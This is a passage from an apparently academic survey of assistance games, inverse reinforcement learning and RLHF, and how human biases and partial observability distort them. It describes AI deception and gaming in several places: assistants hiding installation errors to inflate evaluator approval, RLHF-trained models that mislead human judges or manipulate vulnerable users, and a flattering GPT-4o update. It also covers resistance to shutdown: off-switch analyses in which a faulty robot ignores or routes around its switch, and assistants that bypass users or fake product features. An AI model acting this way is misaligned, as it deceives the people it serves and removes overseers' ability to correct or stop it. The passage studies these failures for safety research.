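If θ could take only 100 values, the office-supplies game would have 3<sup>103</sup> policy pairs, or more than 10<sup>49</sup>. It is easy to solve only because the best policy changes at two values of θ, which a line of algebra can find.

Real people are unlikely to do that algebra before making a paperclip. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns that the equilibria of assistance games may require more strategic skill than people have, and adds spoken instructions to the game. A person can then say "I don't mind which, so make some of both" instead of calculating the 41/92 threshold.

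Finally, the assistant has only three batches to choose from, which leaves almost no room for overoptimisation.

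## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

The person in the office-supplies game knew what she wanted and never chose badly by accident. Real people make mistakes. *Random* errors favour no option in particular, so they tend to cancel out over many choices. *Systematic* errors do more damage because they go in the same direction every time, and collecting more choices does not remove them.

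### A bias towards long answers

Suppose a short answer to some question is truly better than a long one by 0.3 points. Evaluators add 0.5 for length, perhaps because a long answer looks more thorough, so the long answer seems better to them by 0.2. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, they choose it

$$\sigma(-0.3 + 0.5) = \sigma(0.2) \approx 55\%$$

of the time. Without the bias they would choose it 43% of the time.

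A reward model that fits these choices scores the long answer 0.2 higher. The chance that the majority favours the long answer is 84% with 101 comparisons and 99.9% with 1,001, so more data makes the wrong conclusion more likely.

More careful evaluators would not help either. If β rises to 5 and the bias stays the same, they choose the long answer 73% of the time. Two evaluators would then agree 61% of the time instead of about 50%, so a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would think the data had improved.

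Optimisation increases the damage. Suppose each added paragraph lowers an answer's true quality by 0.3 but earns the same bonus of 0.5. After ten added paragraphs, the reward model scores the answer 2 points higher than the original, although it is 3 points worse.

A developer who knew about the bias could subtract it. Any estimate above 0.2 would put the two answers in the right order, and an estimate of 0.5 would recover the true gap. To measure the bias, the developer could show evaluators pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length. The evaluators would pick the longer one 62% of the time. But somebody has to decide that the answers in each pair are equally good. If the evaluators actually like long answers, the 62% reflects a preference, and subtracting it would remove something they want.

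### Goals and biases can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They split a person into two parts, a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. An assistant sees only the policy π that results, and it looks for a pair that satisfies

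$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because we can choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Take a driver who brakes late at every junction. The natural explanation is that she wants to arrive safely and misjudges distances. Three others fit her driving equally well:

- She wants nothing at all, and would drive this way whatever she wanted. This is the pair $(p_\pi, 0)$, a planner that ignores its reward and a reward that is always zero.
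- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, late braking included. This is $(p_g, R_\pi)$, a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the worst action. This is $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, the same pair with both parts reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. Nobody would believe any of them, but her driving does not count against them.

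When an assistant doesn't know how rational a person is, watching them in more environments won't determine their goal. In ordinary IRL, which assumes the person is rational, this often narrows down the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without that assumption, the goal stays undetermined even if the assistant knows exactly what the person would do in every possible state. Whatever the assistant then does, some reward function it cannot rule out would make its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

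### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy, measuring simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the driver's behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs add only a few lines to the program for the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

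A sensible explanation must also record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. It would also depend on whose idea of rationality it used, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann make this part of the argument informally and label its conclusion a conjecture.

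Simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite, and showing this doesn't require the conjecture. If a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits, then so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the opposite but consistently acts against what she wants. The second program is only a couple of minus signs longer. An assistant that chose the wrong pair would work against her as hard as it could.

Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the correct explanation the shortest description. They also hold for some complexity measures that count running time as well as program length.

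### Adding assumptions, or learning the biases

People infer one another's goals all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough to learn the rest from data.

The way a person reaches a decision may also be evidence of what they want. In one poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could examine her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided they could recognize whether she was making a calculation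 about the cards or about Bob.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner from data. Its motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An assistant should infer that the student planned badly. If it assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may decide that the student enjoys writing through the night.

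"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the assistant already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. In the second case, a neural network first learns to plan perfectly and then adjusts to fit what the person does.

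The tests used simulated people in small grid worlds. One acted optimally and five had biases: two were tempted by nearby rewards, one could see only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. Each also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant could earn by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over the six people in each group, noisy and not noisy.

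| What the assistant assumed | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, some goals known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Biases learned from a near-rational start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Near-optimal, with an exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

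The fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. An assistant free to choose any planner and any reward learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted, even though it predicted her actions on new maps at least as well as the other assistants did.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a demonstrator's biases is small compared with the loss from using a neural network as the planner, because an exact planner did much better on the optimal demonstrator. The full results support this only for demonstrators who act without noise, since the exact planner scored about half as much as the best learning method when noise was present.

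The first row is also surprising, because assuming that people are optimal worked well for the biased people without noise and very badly for the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who still reaches the best square shows the assistant where it is, which on these maps is most of the information it needs. So a systematic bias does little harm if it leaves the important part of the behaviour intact.

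A bias can even help the assistant learn what a person wants, if the assistant knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole between a person and two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the assistant learns nothing about her preference. If she is over-optimistic, she takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, and the assistant can see which one it is.

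Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did. If a woman approves a program because she believes it passed its tests, her approval is evidence that she values programs that pass their tests, whether or not this one did. A model of her beliefs lets the assistant interpret her feedback that way. Lang and Forré analyse when the evaluator's values would still be ambiguous, and suggest using the internal representations of large AI models as a proxy for evaluators' beliefs. The proposal is preliminary, and it depends on the belief model, which can also be wrong.

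### How wrong a model can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how wrong the model can be before the inferences drawn from it become unreliable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

The model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities.

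In the length bias example, this limit is a bonus of 0.3. If evaluators added 0.2 for length instead of 0.5, they would still choose the better, short answer 52% of the time. The reward model would rank the two answers correctly, though it would estimate the gap between them as 0.1 instead of 0.3. With a bonus above 0.3, evaluators would choose the worse answer in most comparisons, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

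An assistant may have to choose among the remaining options when the best one is unavailable, so identifying the best one is not always enough. The Boltzmann model can be wrong about β and still rank every policy correctly, but any other error will put some pair of policies in the wrong order for some reward function.

None of the standard models can guarantee even the best policy if the assistant is wrong about the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. Suppose a person values a reward next week at half its worth today, and turns down 1.5 points next week for 1 point now. An assistant that thinks she discounts by only 10% will infer that the later reward is worth less than 1.12 points to her. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising. Designers often pick this factor fairly arbitrarily. The standard models also can't guarantee the best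 policy if the assistant is wrong about how actions change the world.

These results count any departure from the correct answer as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the size of the error, with the distance

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2$$

Here *s* removes the parts of a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, and rescales the rest to length 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. The analysis suggests that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

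This describes what can happen, not what usually does. Shah and colleagues' assistants often earned most of the available reward with a wrong model of the human. But a designer who relies on IRL to learn what people want cannot assume that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct answer.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

With CIRL, an assistant may also misjudge whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming the person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming they are not, and they use the example of a lawn to explain why.

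An assistant watches a woman walk to her door and tries to infer whether she minds people walking on the grass. It starts with a 50% probability that she does. If she minds, she takes the pavement. If she doesn't mind, she takes either route equally often, unless she is teaching the assistant, in which case she always crosses the grass to show that she doesn't mind.

Suppose she takes the pavement. A literal assistant raises its probability that she minds to two thirds, while a pragmatic assistant, which expects to be taught, becomes certain that she minds. If she was teaching, the literal assistant has updated in the right direction but not far enough. If she just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic assistant is certain of something false. It has given the truth a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

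The human data, which favoured the literal assistant, came from a similar task. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points, and the assistant had to work out which were safe. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had not really been teaching, and they found that the teaching model was the better description for only 70% of that group. When they simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

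Even at 90%, though, the simulated pragmatic assistant was ahead, whereas with real people it fell slightly behind. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified.

Giving the pragmatic assistant a more accurate model of its teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. In their example, people with one of two goals send one of three signals, and only the middle signal is ambiguous. One model makes the observed signals four times as likely as the other does, because it gets the frequency of an unambiguous signal right. But it treats the ambiguous signal as equally likely under both goals, when in the data people with one goal sent it twice as often. The other model predicts the signals less well overall but correctly favors that goal when the signal is ambiguous,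 which is the only case where the assistant needs the model to infer the goal. Developers who choose a human model by how well it predicts behavior may therefore choose one that is worse at inferring goals.

A wrong model of the human is a serious problem for CIRL's optimal solutions, in which the human teaches and the assistant expects to be taught. It is less serious for CIRL as a description of the assistant's task, since a designer can still give the assistant a literal model of the human, which doesn't assume the human is teaching.

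### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this with a row of slot machines whose average payouts she does not know. Each round, she asks for a machine, and the assistant decides which one to play. She sees the payout, but the assistant sees only her requests.

If a person already knew the best option and only occasionally asked for a different one, the assistant could choose whichever option she had requested most often. Its expected number of mistakes would then stay below a fixed limit, however many choices it made. If she is still learning which option is best, the same rule can leave the assistant permanently choosing the wrong one. Suppose the better of two restaurants serves her a bad meal on her first visit. She goes to the other, finds it acceptable and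 keeps asking for it. The assistant treats her requests as a settled preference and keeps booking that restaurant, so neither of them discovers that the first one is better.

The paper tested five simulated learners on four machines over 50 rounds. Four of the five did worse with an assistant that treated them as informed but noisy than with one that simply did as they asked. A learner that usually picked the best machine so far lost about 4 points this way, but gained about 2 when the assistant had the correct model of it.

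The assistant helped most when the learner followed a crude rule of staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss. Alone, she never stops wasting turns on bad machines. But the assistant can infer each payout exactly from her requests, so it can work out the best strategy for her. Together they lost 3.5 points relative to always playing the best machine, close to the 3.2 points lost by the best unassisted learner.

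An assistant with a wrong model of how the human learns sometimes still helped. When trained to help the learner that usually picks the best machine so far, the assistant also improved the results of the three other learners with room to improve. An assistant trained on a near-optimal learner made almost every learner worse off. These results all come from simulations, and the paper does not establish which rules real people follow.

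### Do people have a reward function at all?

All this work assumes that a true reward function exists and that the assistant has to find it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that human values take the form of a reward function, partly because some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale.

A woman might have two job offers, one near her parents and one in the field she loves, and be unable to say that either is better. If they were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary for one would make it the better choice, but she still can't say which is better. So neither is better and they aren't equal, and no reward function can represent that. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann formula would interpret her wavering as a sign that the jobs are worth almost the same, and might accept one for her because it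 pays slightly more.

Preferences can also depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people said they valued, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If the answer forms during the questioning, there may have been no earlier answer for the assistant to discover.

*The Specification Trap* (December 2025) extends the criticism to any method that optimises towards a fixed formal statement of values, including assistance games. It argues that facts about behaviour can't establish what ought to happen, that human values conflict and have no common measure, and that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates. The first argument also underlies Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and they trace that argument to David Hume.

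Defenders of preference-based methods can reasonably answer part of this objection, because much behaviour that looks like a changing preference fits a fixed reward function combined with a bias or with learning. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, yet take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Shah and colleagues reproduce this reversal with a person whose goals never change but who overvalues immediate rewards. The slot-machine player's requests also change while the payouts she cares about stay the same.

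However, a fixed reward function with a suitable planner can explain *any* behaviour, so finding one that fits is no evidence that people have one. The better defence is that a reward function is a useful approximation when someone wants tomato soup, even if it doesn't describe her whole life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, agreed on by the people the systems affect. This avoids adding up everyone's preferences on one scale. But the system would still have to learn the standards from what people say and do, and people's biases would distort that evidence just as they distort evidence about preferences.

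### Which methods are most exposed?

When the person is biased, imitation degrades more gradually than the other methods, because its training doesn't reward the model for exaggerating the person's mistakes. A model that imitates writers whose answers are a paragraph too long will write answers that are about a paragraph too long. This conclusion follows from how imitation works, but no experiment has compared the methods on the same biased people.

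Learning from human feedback works well when errors in the feedback are random and badly when they are systematic, because optimisation magnifies systematic errors. The evidence for this method is better than for the others because it comes from real people. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, for example, the labellers liked copied sentences, so the model learned to copy sentences into its summaries.

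IRL and CIRL can fail suddenly, depending on their model of the human. When Shah and colleagues' assistant assumed an optimal person but the person was noisy and otherwise unbiased, it earned 8.5% of the possible reward. It earned 90.7% with the Boltzmann model, which allows for noise. A CIRL assistant can still correct itself during the task, unless its model of the human has ruled out the truth. Such misplaced certainty is especially worrying when the assistant must decide whether to let someone switch it off.

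Inverse reward design is exposed to a designer's consistent oversights, like the forgotten flower bed, but nobody knows how often real designers make them.

Debate does not require a model of what the judge wants, so it avoids having to separate her goals from her biases, but it is still vulnerable to any mistake she makes consistently.

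## Which methods reward an AI for misleading or overriding people?

A person's mistakes do more harm when an AI system is rewarded for causing them. This can happen under RLHF because the policy trains on a prediction of what people will approve, so an answer that wins approval by fooling people scores as well as one that deserves it. In a CIRL game, the assistant's reward is the human's true reward, whatever she thinks of the result. If the assistant hides a broken installation from her, they both still lose reward because the installation is broken. This is the main argument about incentives in CIRL's favour.

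*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a small game in which an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default. The installation works half the time. The assistant can turn logging on first, which makes any error visible. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she does nothing and the pair earn 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, and they earn 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, although half the time the log will show that it failed.

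Imitation does not reward an AI for misleading anyone. Inverse reward design uses no further input from the designer after she writes the reward function, so the AI has no later approval to win. Debate rewards winning, so it can reward a critic for exploiting its judge.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened, such as a log file instead of the whole computer. They assume an evaluator forms a belief about the hidden part and compares runs by their expected value under that belief. Under this assumption, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

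One of their examples is again an assistant that installs software. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, and a failure with the message hidden −5, because the user will waste time finding the fault. Logging errors honestly is then worth 1 on average, and hiding them 0.5. But an evaluator who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid a failure, and that not trying is worth 0, she values the empty log at −1. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 2.5 on average, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. The incentive disappears only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 80%.

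Write $G$ for the true value of a run and $G_{obs}$ for the value the evaluator expects from what she saw. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{obs})$$

The first is how much she overestimates the run, and the second is how much she underestimates it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes her average overestimate higher than it would be under the truly best policy, and looks better to her as a result. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 2.

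A policy shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimate but earns less true reward. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who could explain last week's work to an adviser in 15 minutes, but spends their whole weekly one-hour meeting on it and leaves no time to plan the next step. An assistant does the same if it prints long logs the user doesn't want so that evaluators don't suspect it of skipping the job.

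They prove that, if chance plays no part in what evaluators see, any policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The same holds for direct preference optimization.

A developer could instead tell the learning algorithm what the evaluators were able to see. In four small simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, this correction led to the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors, so no set of comparisons could show how much the evaluator minded the difference.

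### Evidence from people and simulated users

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody is trying to make them do so. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The reading task used two versions of the reward, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

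People then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
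| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly got better at either task, yet people approved of their work more often. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The reading model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

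This is better evidence than a simulation because the people were real and the training was ordinary, but the models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators had limited time. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

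Ratings from a product's users bring a further problem, because some users are easier to fool than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who recruited 20 testers at random from such a population would have a 67% chance of getting no vulnerable users. The experiment doesn't measure how many real users are vulnerable.

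OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. The model had done well in tests before release, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Measuring users' approval was a poor way to find a problem that came partly from rewarding that approval.

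### The off-switch game

An AI system that can't win a person's approval may still be able to act without it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an assistant would leave its off switch working. The assistant is considering an action and doesn't know whether it is good for the human. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

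Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| Assistant's choice | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *p* | 6 − 10*p* |

A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. One who errs sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one, so deferring earns

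$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-p) - 0.4 \times 10 \times p = 6 - 10p$$

Deferring beats acting only if *p* is below 0.4, the probability that the assistant would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, an assistant that leans towards acting should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% sure the action is good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

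An assistant that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a human. It gets 10 either way if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of a human mistake makes deferring worse than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the assistant assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The assistant defers because her decision is evidence about what she wants, not because it has any built-in respect for the switch. If lightning tripped the switch just as often as she would, but at random, the assistant would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

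They also calculate the advantage of deferring when the human is fallible and the assistant's belief about the action's value, *U*, follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance *v*:

$$\Delta = v\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and her choices track the action's value. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. The second term should outweigh the first when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to nursery, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

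The assistant is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore leaves designers with what *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes as a fine balance between an assistant that is too sure of itself to let people stop it and one that asks too often to be useful.

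### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The theorem assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they are wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either earns 2 or loses 50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

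An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which causes an average loss of 2.5. This loss exceeds the game's maximum reward, so no human strategy makes the robot worth running.

Carey then supposes that designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch. The human can now ask every robot for the safe action and switch off any that does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route where the switch doesn't work if that route leads to its goal. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, a sound robot also shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the robot expected to earn after reaching the switch, a trivial gain from avoiding the switch brings the old behaviour back.

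This objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code working, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

An assistant that reads people too literally can also resist correction, even without a bug. In the block-stacking example, the person who wanted the wide shape could do nothing to convince a literal assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is a general limit. If every best action for a person's goal is also a best action for another goal, the assistant's confidence in the true goal after seeing such an action cannot exceed a ceiling below 100%.

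An assistant may also stop deferring when the model is right. In the +10/−10 example, it gains 4 by deferring to a perfect human because she knows something it doesn't. If it could learn this another way, perhaps by watching her for a week, it would earn 6 on average without asking her, but only 5 by deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If the switch is not the only source of information, the assistant might disable it, learn what it needs and then decide.

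Critics of assistance games call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An assistant defers to a human because it expects to learn from her decision. Once it has learned all it can from her, it may still be unsure what she wants, but it no longer has this reason to defer, so it acts on its average estimate of what she wants.

Stuart Russell and his co-authors on the off-switch paper give a two-part answer. First, if the assistant knows what she wants and she is about to make a mistake, it should try to prevent the mistake, as the car does with the toddler. Second, even an assistant that fully knows her reward function can have a reason to let her stop it, because she may know facts it doesn't, such as that the bridge ahead is closed.

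The second part is a good reply as long as she knows things the assistant doesn't, which may happen less often as AI systems improve. The first part is reassuring only if the assistant really does know what it claims to know, and Carey's faulty robot would give the same justification for ignoring her.

### When the human and the assistant know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational human and a shared reward. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

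| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she can't tell which code it has. Her best plan is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, she follows the same plan and they earn 1.75 on average. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so an assistant that shares her goal exactly will bypass her half the time.

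Giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit, but runs one kind of code without asking if she can see the whole number. The extra information raises the pair's average reward from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her short messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, a single extra message changes its behavior from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

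As expected, the assistant can always defer without losing reward if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. Garber and colleagues show what can happen between these extremes, but not how often it happens. Each time the assistant defers less, the pair earn more reward, so this isn't a failure within the model. In practice, a developer who sees an assistant bypass its user can't easily tell whether it did so for the user's benefit or because of a sign error.

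Hidden information also weakens the claim that a CIRL assistant has no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere with what the human sees.

An assistant may hide information from a user because it has no other way to tell her something it knows. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can only edit the list, it should remove the versions that won't work. This hides those versions from her, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

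The assistant may also mislead her to learn what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor and little about its brand, but neither computer on offer has one. Her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one computer look as if it has a graphics processor, it can learn whether she cares about having one, which is more useful for later jobs. Most people would call this lying, even though it is for her benefit. Both reasons for misleading her disappear if she and the assistant can talk freely and understand each other.

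The third reason is that she makes mistakes. She has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. She would learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual, but only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, she values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she chooses less carefully when she learns that the better setting is worth only 1. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, and a person who read the manual might reasonably object.

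Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more useful hiding products became. When her choices were almost random, the best assistant hid all but one product, making the choice for her. The researchers suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users overrule them.

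CIRL removes the reward for winning undeserved approval, but it doesn't guarantee openness. It gives the assistant a reason to be open only when the assistant estimates that openness will help the person.

### When to ask and when to trust

The off-switch game has no penalty for asking the human. Real people have limited time, and a penalty of *c* per question reduces the value of deferring to 6 − 10*p* − *c*. If the human errs 10% of the time, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 3.

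In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) make this cost part of a game with many steps. At each step, the AI system either *plays* (acts alone) or *asks*, and the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee* it. She can change the action or shut the system down only if it asks and she oversees. She can't intervene if it plays, because Overman and Bayati want to study what would make a system ask voluntarily.

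Their first theorem covers games where a single shared function tracks what each player gains from changing their own policy. If asking also burdens the system, no move towards autonomy that benefits the system can harm the human. In their second theorem, both players receive the same reward, which penalises safety violations, asking and overseeing. Some pair of policies then avoids all violations with as little oversight as possible, and neither player can do better by switching to another safe policy.

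In a grid world with lava, the system learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. The overseer didn't know the goal and only picked a random move that avoided the lava, yet the pair had no violations. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models with 30 billion parameters on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and violations fell. The second model played the human, so the result doesn't show that real people would learn when to oversee.

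The guarantees also depend on someone setting the penalties correctly. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, which is reasonable for a hazard like lava. But for the harms that worry people most, writing the penalty may be as hard as writing the reward function.

### From an objective to a trained network

These theorems describe players who maximise the reward in the game's definition. Defining the game doesn't create such a player, so developers have to train a neural network, and training only favours behaviour that scores well on the tasks it covers.

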